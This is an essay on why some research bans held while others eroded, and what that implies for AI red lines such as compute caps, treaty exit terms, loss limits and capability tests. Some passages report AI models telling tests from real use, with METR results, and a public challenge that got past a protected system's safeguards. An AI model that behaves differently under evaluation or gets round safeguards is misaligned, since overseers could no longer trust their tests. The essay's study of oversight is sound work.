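The legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls something a slippery slope when a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will take a decision you oppose. He argues that a good distinction between the first step and the last helps only if other people will still insist on it later, so the distinction alone is not enough reason to dismiss a slippery-slope argument, as people often do. Slippery slopes can arise in many ways, and three of them bear on these cases.

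**Lower costs.** Suppose a town is deciding whether to install street cameras. 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both but would accept cameras alone. In each of the last two groups, 30% think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42% of the vote, while a proposal for cameras alone passes with 56%. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection to their cost disappears and face recognition passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

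Laboratory research on edited embryos could weaken opposition to edited births. Many expert bodies accept the research but oppose the births, and nearly all of them give safety as a reason. If an expert objects only on grounds of safety, each successful experiment removes part of the objection.

Laws can change people's attitudes because most people have no time to study a complicated question, so they reasonably treat an existing law as some evidence that its principle is sound. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where people trust the institution behind the law, have no firm opinion and think the subject needs experts. All three are true of much of genetics. The expert reports of 2015 to 2018 on heritable editing may be an example, since each body could treat the conditions set in earlier reports as a respectable starting point.

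**Tolerance of small changes.** Voters may ignore a series of small changes that they would have opposed as a single proposal. Journalists also lose interest after several changes, and anyone who fights a minor one risks looking like an extremist. The AI companies' frameworks are the clearest case in the table, since few of the edits Zhu counted would have made news on their own.

Two cases count against Volokh's mechanisms, which predict that a first exception or relaxation will make the next one easier. Britain has not widened its 2015 exception for mitochondrial donation, and cloning human embryos for research has not led to a confirmed birth, although opponents warned that it would. Making a step easier matters little if hardly anyone wants the result. Anthropic's February 2026 repeal of its pause also fits the mechanisms poorly, because the company made the change in one large step and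 announced it.

A firm limit can also make people more willing to allow what falls within it. Volokh points out that voters may reject a useful reform because they fear where it will lead, and that a reliable barrier against those later steps can win them over. Mary Warnock defended the 14-day limit on embryo research in much the same way. Symons reports in *Rethinking the 14 day rule* that she thought only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope. The limit made the research politically acceptable, so the scientists it restricted had a good reason to defend it for many years.

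### Weak demand

A simpler theory is that bans last when few people want to do the forbidden thing, or when nobody can do it yet. If so, pressure on a ban will begin when crossing the line becomes both possible and rewarding, however the rule is worded.

The 14-day limit is the best evidence for this theory, since scientists gave up nothing by obeying it until 2016. As *The 14 Day Embryo Rule*, an article in a Houston health law journal, puts it, "It is easy to promise not to do something that you cannot do." *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, instead credits the limit's clarity and stability, and the public trust it has fostered. Both explanations could be true. Clarity and trust may help explain why the law has survived ten years of pressure since 2016, but the 26 years before that are weak evidence that either helped.

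The theory also fits cloning, although it is hard to tell which of the rival explanations for the absence of human clones is right. It fits the AI companies' promises too, which began to weaken as models became more capable and valuable.

Weak demand explains the restrictions on heritable editing less well. Investors have put more money into it since 2018, yet the laws have become stricter. Weak demand also fails to explain nuclear restraint, since Dulles and some military planners wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons and had plenty available.

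### Technologies that people left alone

Research on technological restraint deals with this problem directly by looking for cases where people had a strong reason to develop something and held back. Jeffrey Heninger studied three for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises them:

- Geoengineering, such as spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it.
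- Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. Researchers ran the first such vaccine trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can be strong enough to stop a valuable technology, especially when they support enforceable rules. A drug company that defied regulators by infecting volunteers would have risked losing its standing in medicine as well as being fined. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

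Scientists have unusual influence early in a field's development, whether to hold research back or to get it started. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. A norm that depends on a small community can therefore be effective for decades and still collapse quickly.

Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Geoengineering could benefit the whole world, but no company could collect most of that benefit, so the temptation for any one actor may have been fairly small. Korzekwa expects developers to capture more of the value of AI, which makes these cases less encouraging for AI than the trillions in potential value suggest.

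Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog covers far more cases in less depth. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust". English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The sawmill case shows that legal uncertainty can deter investment even when no ban exists.

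Maas identifies some features that seem to have helped governments and companies hold back from developing a technology: a long and uncertain path to a working product, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Human cloning had most of these features, but AI has them weakly or not at all, since companies can sell each intermediate model.

Maas thinks the record of restraint is better than a theory of rational self-interest would predict, and that many cases have left no public trace. That may be right, but a list of restraint cases can't show how often restraint succeeds unless someone also counts the technologies that people feared and built anyway.

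### Why gain-of-function rules tightened

The main theories explain the gain-of-function rules poorly. Under the theories of slippery slopes and focal points, the move to case-by-case review in 2017 should have led to further loosening, but stricter rules followed in 2024 and 2026. Falling demand doesn't explain the change either, since there is no sign that virologists had lost interest in the work.

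Another of Volokh's mechanisms comes closer to explaining the 2026 policy. Some people think a ban slightly unwise but dislike an unenforced ban even more, because it leads people to ignore the law. In Volokh's example, a lightly enforced ban on marijuana passes with 60% of the vote, and so does a later proposal to enforce it strictly. A strict ban from the start would have won only 50%, too little to change the law. A slippery slope can therefore lead to stricter rules. Critics of the 2017 system mainly complained that funding agencies weren't sending risky projects for review, and the 2026 policy addresses this with written declarations and audits.

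Volokh, in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, adds that a nuanced rule may not last because each decision takes effort and carries a high risk of error. His argument explains why officials promised a simpler standard in 2026 better than it explains the policy they wrote, which still depends on case-by-case judgement.

The pandemic is a likelier cause of the new rules than poor enforcement, which probably did more to shape their content. Korzekwa found that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study. Korzekwa could not tell whether such events change opinion or mainly give existing opponents a memorable example. The timing suggests that the pandemic did have an effect, since the government tightened its rules only after 2020.

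### Weighing the causes

**Strength of demand** explains more of the outcomes in the table than any other cause, mainly because pressure on the 14-day limit and on companies' promises grew as crossing the line became possible or profitable. But demand matters only when it comes from someone who can collect the benefit, as Korzekwa's cases show. It also matters whether the people able to cross the line gain from keeping it, as embryo researchers once did and companies developing ordinary gene therapies still do.

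A ban can also keep demand low. Until about 1970, the cost of nuclear plants in the United States and France fell as companies built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction in the United States, and companies had less chance to learn to build plants cheaply. The bans on cloning probably had a similar effect, so they may explain some of the restraint that seems due to weak demand.

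**Ease of detection** explains little about which bans held. A private clinic could hide a cloned or edited child fairly easily, yet there are no confirmed births from cloning and three from heritable editing. AI companies weakened promises in their frameworks even though anyone could see the change by comparing versions. Detection probably matters more for what happens after a breach, because China could not have prosecuted an experiment it never discovered. Poor detection also makes it harder to tell whether a ban held, so that verdict is less certain for cloning than for the 14-day limit in Britain, where inspectors can check the records.

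**Control of the wording** better separates the bans that held from those that eroded. In 2016 the 14-day limit came under the same scientific pressure everywhere. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose members do the research, dropped the limit from its guidelines in 2021, while the UK Parliament has kept it in British law. The comparison is not quite clean, because British ministers have cited lack of time rather than support for the limit, but a slow process for changing a rule also helps preserve it.

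Control over a rule's wording has more effect on how often the rule changes than on whether it gets stricter or weaker. The US executive branch has written four gain-of-function policies since 2014, and two were stricter than the one before. Rules tend to weaken when the people who control the wording also want to cross the line. This is true of the AI companies, and partly true of the agencies that decided whether their own virus projects fell under the pause. Schelling saw the value of this control in ordinary bargaining, where much of the skill lies in framing the question before the talks begin, and a negotiator who dislikes the obvious answer can keep adding definitions until it is no longer obvious.

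The American budget clause on edited embryos is an exception. Congress could drop it in any year but has kept it for eleven years, so a rule that is easy to change can still last if no powerful group wants to change it.

**Coverage of private and foreign actors** matters mainly when demand is strong. No clinic is known to have taken advantage of the lack of a cloning law in some American states. The Baker Institute's *Moving the Line* found American scientists reluctant to break the 14-day guideline, even though no federal law bound them. But patients do travel for mitochondrial donation, and some embryo-editing companies have considered working abroad. Gaps in coverage have done the most damage to the AI companies' promises. Several companies now tie their safeguards to what rivals do, and Anthropic cited the need for industry-wide action when it dropped its unilateral pause.

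Demand and control of the wording therefore seem to matter most, in that order, though the order is close to a guess. Coverage becomes important when demand is high, and detection has made the least visible difference so far.

### Better tests

Five cases are too few to determine which of at least four possible causes explains why some bans held and others eroded. The cases are also not fully independent, because the cloning, embryo and editing rules share many of the same countries, advisers and arguments. And because the cases are famous, they probably leave out bans that lapsed without anyone noticing and bans so uncontroversial that nobody wrote about them.

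The causes also overlap. Legislatures usually controlled the rule where demand for the banned activity was weak, but the interested party often controlled it where demand was strong. The case of a company that wants to release a model and can rewrite its own promise supports both explanations.

Whether a ban appears to have held or eroded also depends on when it is judged. In 2018, an observer would have said that a weaker limit had clearly replaced a firm one in the gain-of-function rules. The same observer might have expected the ban on heritable editing to collapse after the first births, partly because the sociologist John Evans had already argued that the moral barrier to it was failing.

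The most useful cases to study would be those that separate the possible causes. Nuclear restraint is probably the best, because the governments that wanted freedom to use the weapons also controlled the decision, and they still held back. That counts against both weak demand and control of the wording as complete explanations, and supports Schelling's focal-point explanation. Poison gas would also be worth studying, because the same simple limit held in the Second World War but did not stop Iraq from using chemical weapons later. A comparison might show what else a focal point needs in order to hold.

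Human challenge trials are a different kind of case because the benefits were large in 2020 and independent ethics boards controlled approval. The method was also not new, since researchers had run at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018. If vaccine companies pressed hard for these trials and the boards refused, that would be good evidence that independent control can withstand strong demand. If the companies hardly asked, it would be another case of weak demand.

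France and Italy had access to the same nuclear power technology and adopted opposite policies, which allows a comparison between countries. Embryo models allow another, because Australia's legal definition of an embryo covers some of them and Britain's apparently does not. Researchers could compare how much of each country's work stops, moves abroad or continues under another name.

The most informative study would choose its cases without knowing how they ended. Someone could list every research ban and moratorium that governments, funders and professional bodies adopted in a given decade, record the answers to the five questions at the start, and only then look up what happened. The list would include obscure rules and failures, and would give a rough idea of how often bans last.

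## Institutional features that could keep AI red lines stable

Strong demand and control of the wording seem to have done the most to decide which earlier bans held. People who design red lines for AI can do little about demand, which is already strong. They can decide how to write a limit, who applies it and how it ends. Judging by the biological bans and the AI companies' promises, seven features would help:

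1. a test on something outsiders can observe
2. legal reach over private and foreign developers
3. a responsible body with no stake in the research
4. a public and demanding procedure for amending the rule
5. conditions for relaxing it, fixed in advance
6. duties to report breaches, and penalties for people who help with them
7. a default that keeps the ban in force if nobody acts.

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research probably comes closest to having all of these features, although there are no set conditions for relaxing it and it applies only in Britain.

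### A test that outsiders can observe

When a red line has an observable test, people can argue about whether an act happened instead of how dangerous it was. An inspector of embryo research needs only dates and records, but the officials who applied the 2014 pause on virus research had to predict the result of an experiment.

Most AI capability thresholds also depend on judgement. Jackson and colleagues point out that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for help with biological weapons, identifies the right worry but is too vague for consistent enforcement. California law uses numbers, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But these numbers measure the harm, so a developer still has to judge whether a model could contribute to it.

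Outsiders can count mostly inputs in AI, such as chips and the calculations used in training. These track danger only loosely, because a company may learn to build a dangerous model with fewer of them, and this is the main objection to basing red lines on inputs. But a red line written as a vague phrase is hard to enforce from the start, while a regulator can revise a numerical limit that has stopped tracking the danger, and everyone can see the revision.

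### Reach over private and foreign developers

A ban that misses some developers gives those it covers a reason to move or to demand an exemption. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

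Chips give governments an unusual way to reach foreign developers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could therefore track the chips from the factory, whoever bought them. Fertility clinics and virology laboratories don't depend on any comparable bottleneck.

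Some countries would still refuse to join, and others might hide chips in military data centres. Barnett thinks governments could later reverse a refusal to allow inspections but might never be able to undo a wide spread of chips. Coverage does not have to be complete, as long as the hidden chips are too few to train a dangerous model. How many is too few depends on how much computation such a model needs, and that amount keeps falling.

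### A body with no stake in the research

Funding agencies decided whether their own virus projects fell under the 2014 pause, and AI companies mostly interpret their own safety tests. An independent body removes that conflict of interest, though it may still come to agree with the researchers. Britain's embryo regulator backed a longer time limit on embryo research in 2024, but it had to ask Parliament to change the law.

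Even a numerical limit on AI would need outside experts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that auditors would have to read a company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Few people outside the companies can do this work, so a regulator would probably have to hire former employees and bar them from holding shares in AI developers.

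Another objection is that an independent regulator may be too cautious. One answer is for the regulator to establish the facts, such as how much computation a company used, and for elected politicians to decide whether the benefits justify a higher limit.

### Amendment in public

When a rule-maker has to publish a proposed change and its reasons in advance, opponents have time to respond. Starting in 1978, the US National Institutes of Health did this for changes to its recombinant DNA guidelines. The AI companies, by contrast, did not clearly announce most of the changes that weakened their safety frameworks.

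A law on AI could make the regulator list every change to a limit and require a vote of legislators to loosen one. Because AI changes faster than legislatures do, the regulator could tighten a limit at once, subject to later review. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not treat tightening and loosening differently. It keeps the number of parties needed for a change small so that they can respond quickly, which would also help them loosen limits quickly.

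### Finke on how an agreement should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) is the most detailed work on the conditions for relaxing AI limits. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a treaty capping the computation used to train a model. The signatories cannot switch off each other's AI, so a country that breaks the treaty mainly risks its reputation. Relaxing the treaty means raising the cap, and raising it far enough would effectively end the treaty.

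Finke looked at how earlier agreements end, including treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions under which it has done its job and can end. They mostly explain how a country may leave while the problem remains:

- The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms ran for 15 years and could continue in five-year extensions. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.
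- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but a similar withdrawal clause, which the United States used in 2002.
- North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.
- The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed countries mainly to research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding limits, and no country has left either agreement.

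Finke then judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition should hold only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies try to meet it cheaply or opponents try to block it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a country that changes its mind needs a lawful way out, or it may simply break the agreement.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
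- **Precedent:** countries are more likely to trust an arrangement that has worked before.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
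| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. Finke rates an absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but also says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A few years without incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence about the more powerful models that the cap forbids.

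Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only option with high accuracy. But it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the 3,000-hour trial had counted as proof under a treaty, the cap would have been loosened too early.

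Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to write the relaxation conditions. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society, and the member countries would have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members would want time to stay ahead of an outsider building one. Without such an outsider, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

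The plan's main strength is applying the cap from the first day and leaving the hardest question until there is better evidence. Its main weakness is the expiry date, because extending the cap requires agreement, and a deadlock would apparently end it however dangerous AI still was. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting a fixed limit to expire could spend the time preparing for faster development. Keeping the cap until the members accept the conditions for raising it would be safer, though some countries might then refuse to sign.

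### Reports and penalties

A forbidden project usually needs several people, any of whom could report it. According to Greely, none of the seven American academics who had discussed embryo editing with He Jiankui disclosed what they knew, and one did not know whom to tell. A Chinese court convicted two of He's colleagues, which gives anyone invited to join a similar project a reason to refuse.

An AI law could require employees, chip sellers and data-centre operators to report suspected breaches and protect them from retaliation. It could also punish people who knowingly help with a forbidden training run. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret project.

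Harsh penalties can also discourage people from reporting violations, because those who know the most have often taken part. A law could offer leniency to the first participant who comes forward, as competition authorities do with price-fixing cartels. The law should also spare people who make honest mistakes, unlike the 2026 virus policy, which can punish them.

### What happens if nobody acts

Opponents can end a ban that has an expiry date just by delaying its renewal. The US clause against edited embryos has this weakness because it must be renewed every year, whereas Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research stays in force until Parliament changes it.

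Two of the AI proposals in Congress set different defaults. The MONITOR Act would block a release until the government approved it, while the FRONTIER Act would not. For treaties, the default already favours staying in. Finke explains that a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A narrow exception covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks it might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

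A permanent default can also preserve a bad rule, because the rule's supporters may refuse to reconsider it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a public review every few years while the ban stays in force.

### What a fixed computing cap permits

A fixed computing cap allows more capable AI systems over time, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. If that amount falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap *C* can produce a system as capable as a run of *C* × *gᵗ* would today.

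Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for *g*, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The table shows how much more a fixed cap would permit at each rate.

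| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| 2.7× (older estimate) | 2.7× | 20× | 140× |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10× | 1,000× | 100,000× |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 50× | 125,000× | 310 million× |

The draft treaty would cap new models at 10²⁴ calculations. The best guess is that after one year, a developer who obeyed the cap could build a model that would take 10²⁵ calculations today, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. The equivalent would be 10²⁷ after three years, ten times the level that defines a frontier model in California, and 10²⁹ after five years.

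The yearly rate is very uncertain, so the five-year figures are not forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, using a method its authors consider "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a rate well above that median. Epoch AI's author also has doubts about the best guess, because 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar.

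A cap on training compute might itself slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older design and found that the modern models' efficiency advantage grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI puts that advantage at 6.3× for 10¹⁵ calculations and 26× for 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers limited to smaller training runs would miss some of these gains. Even at the rate of 2.23× a year that Epoch AI derives from the paper's results, a fixed cap would permit 55 times as much effective compute after five years. But the experiments were small and did not account for better data.

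Developers can also save computation by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the computation. Under a cap, developers could still distill today's best models, but nobody could train a larger one. Progress might therefore be fast until small models matched today's best, and slower after that.

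### Fixed caps, falling caps and capability tests

To offset these gains, the cap would have to fall at the same rate. If the gains are 10× a year, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²³ after one year, 10²¹ after three and 10¹⁹ after five.

Training runs of that size would be very hard to find. The 16 H100 chips that the draft treaty lets people keep outside declared facilities could exceed the three-year cap in about 17 hours and the five-year cap in ten minutes. A government could require people to declare smaller groups of chips, but it would then have to inspect many more groups. Barnett expects computing limits to become unworkable if a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model, and so thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research.

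Regulators would also have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. If they lowered the cap tenfold each year and efficiency improved only threefold, the cap would be 37 times too strict after three years, and the opposite mistake would make it 37 times too loose.

A capability test avoids this problem by measuring what a model can do, however little computation was used to train it. But the test can only be run once the model has been trained, and it may miss something. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. *Notes*, a list of short research updates from the AI testing organisation METR, describes a November 2026 experiment with 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment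 tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure that falls between computation and capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the initial stage of training. Companies would agree on a loss that no model may go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. The proposal includes a condition for relaxing the limit, but the companies still have to choose the milestone.

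A limit on pretraining loss would stay as strict as pretraining became more efficient, because a better algorithm would reach the same limit with less computation. It would also begin to constrain developers quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

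But pretraining is only part of how a model learns. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss could therefore have allowed most of the progress made in those years. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

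Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but sees three drawbacks, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

- The limit could stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale of general ability, against 149 for o3.
- A company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without making the model weaker.
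- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

As an extreme example of gaming, Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad score but could still be very capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then catch up quickly once the limit ended. They support the proposal anyway, because a delay would be useful and auditors would probably notice obvious cheating. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at a fixed loss, publicly downloadable models still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

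| | Fixed cap | Falling cap | Loss limit | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors measure | Computation used in training | The same, against a lower number each year | Errors in predicting unseen text | Performance on dangerous tasks |
| When they can apply it | Before training | Before training | During or after pretraining | Once there is a model to test |
| Effect of better algorithms | The cap permits more capable models | Little, if the cap falls at the right rate | Later training can still add ability | None in principle |
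| Main weakness | Loses force each year | Soon covers runs too small to find | Companies can game it | Can miss or underestimate abilities |

The most promising arrangement is probably a computing cap that test results can lower but not raise. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is good evidence for a stricter cap, but a test that finds none may have missed one. A loss limit could be a further check for the companies with the largest models.

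### Where AI differs from biology

No biological ban in the earlier cases faced commercial and military demand as strong as that for AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved in developing AI as it becomes important to their armies and economies. The closest biological precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. No country has withdrawn from it, but Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted a violation. A country that wants a forbidden capability may prefer violating the treaty to leaving it.

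AI developers can also cross a line by accident, unlike scientists who start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company that trains a model to write software may find that the model can also break into computers. Virus research has a similar problem, since an altered virus can turn out to be more transmissible than expected. An AI law could copy the 2026 virus policy's rule that scientists must stop and report such work.

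An AI company may not notice that its model has crossed a red line, because a model can behave differently in a test, whereas an embryo develops the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

The most important difference may be how easily people can copy software. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained, so Barnett considers creating such a model almost irreversible. China could still prevent another case like He Jiankui's by passing a stricter law after his experiment, but doing the same after someone has released a dangerous model would not recall the copies.

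An AI red line therefore has to work mainly before training, so an observable test, based on chips or computation, matters more than observable tests did in biology. Broad legal coverage and an independent body also matter more, because one company outside the rules could create a model that everyone can copy. A default that blocks training or release until someone approves it also carries over well despite these differences.

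Conditions for relaxing a red line are harder to apply to AI, since nobody can yet say what would show that a much more capable model is safe. Duties to report breaches should work as long as AI projects need many people. If AI systems come to do most of the research, fewer employees will know enough to report a breach, and governments will have to rely more on inspecting the chips.

### The case for adaptive rules

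Critics of rigid limits argue that people stop respecting a rule once it plainly forbids harmless or useful work. They prefer rules that change with the evidence. The recombinant DNA guidelines, for example, loosened as the feared hazards failed to appear. If Congress had written the 1976 version into law, laboratories might have spent many more years taking unnecessary precautions. The ozone agreements also began with research and added binding limits later.

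Other flexible arrangements have worked less well. Case-by-case review of virus research drew complaints from both scientists and their critics. AI companies are free to revise their frameworks, and have mostly done so to weaken existing commitments. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own climate targets. New targets were due in February 2025, but by September only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted them, according to Finke.

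The record of rigid rules is also mixed. The 14-day limit restricts research that many scientists want to do, and they have asked Parliament to change it instead of breaking it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set exact limits on the size of warships and their guns, but several countries broke its terms or its spirit, and Japan eventually gave notice to end it.

Flexibility alone does not explain which rules succeeded. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the ozone agreements changed through open procedures, and each change applied to everyone the rule covered. Under the Paris Agreement and the company frameworks, each party largely chose its own terms. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that an AI red line can change often without losing force, as long as the companies it restricts do not control the changes.

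A rule can change and still be a bright line. If legislators raise a cap on training compute tenfold after a public vote, every developer still faces a clear limit. But if an official may approve any training run that seems safe, the cap has become a standard, and companies will argue over each case.

The critics' argument is strongest against a falling cap. On the tenfold schedule, after five years a university with 16 chips would break the law if it trained a new model for more than ten minutes. Few people would think it reasonable to outlaw that, even if the calculation behind the cap were correct. A government that wanted to keep public support would probably have to stop lowering the cap before then and rely more on capability tests, despite what those tests can miss.
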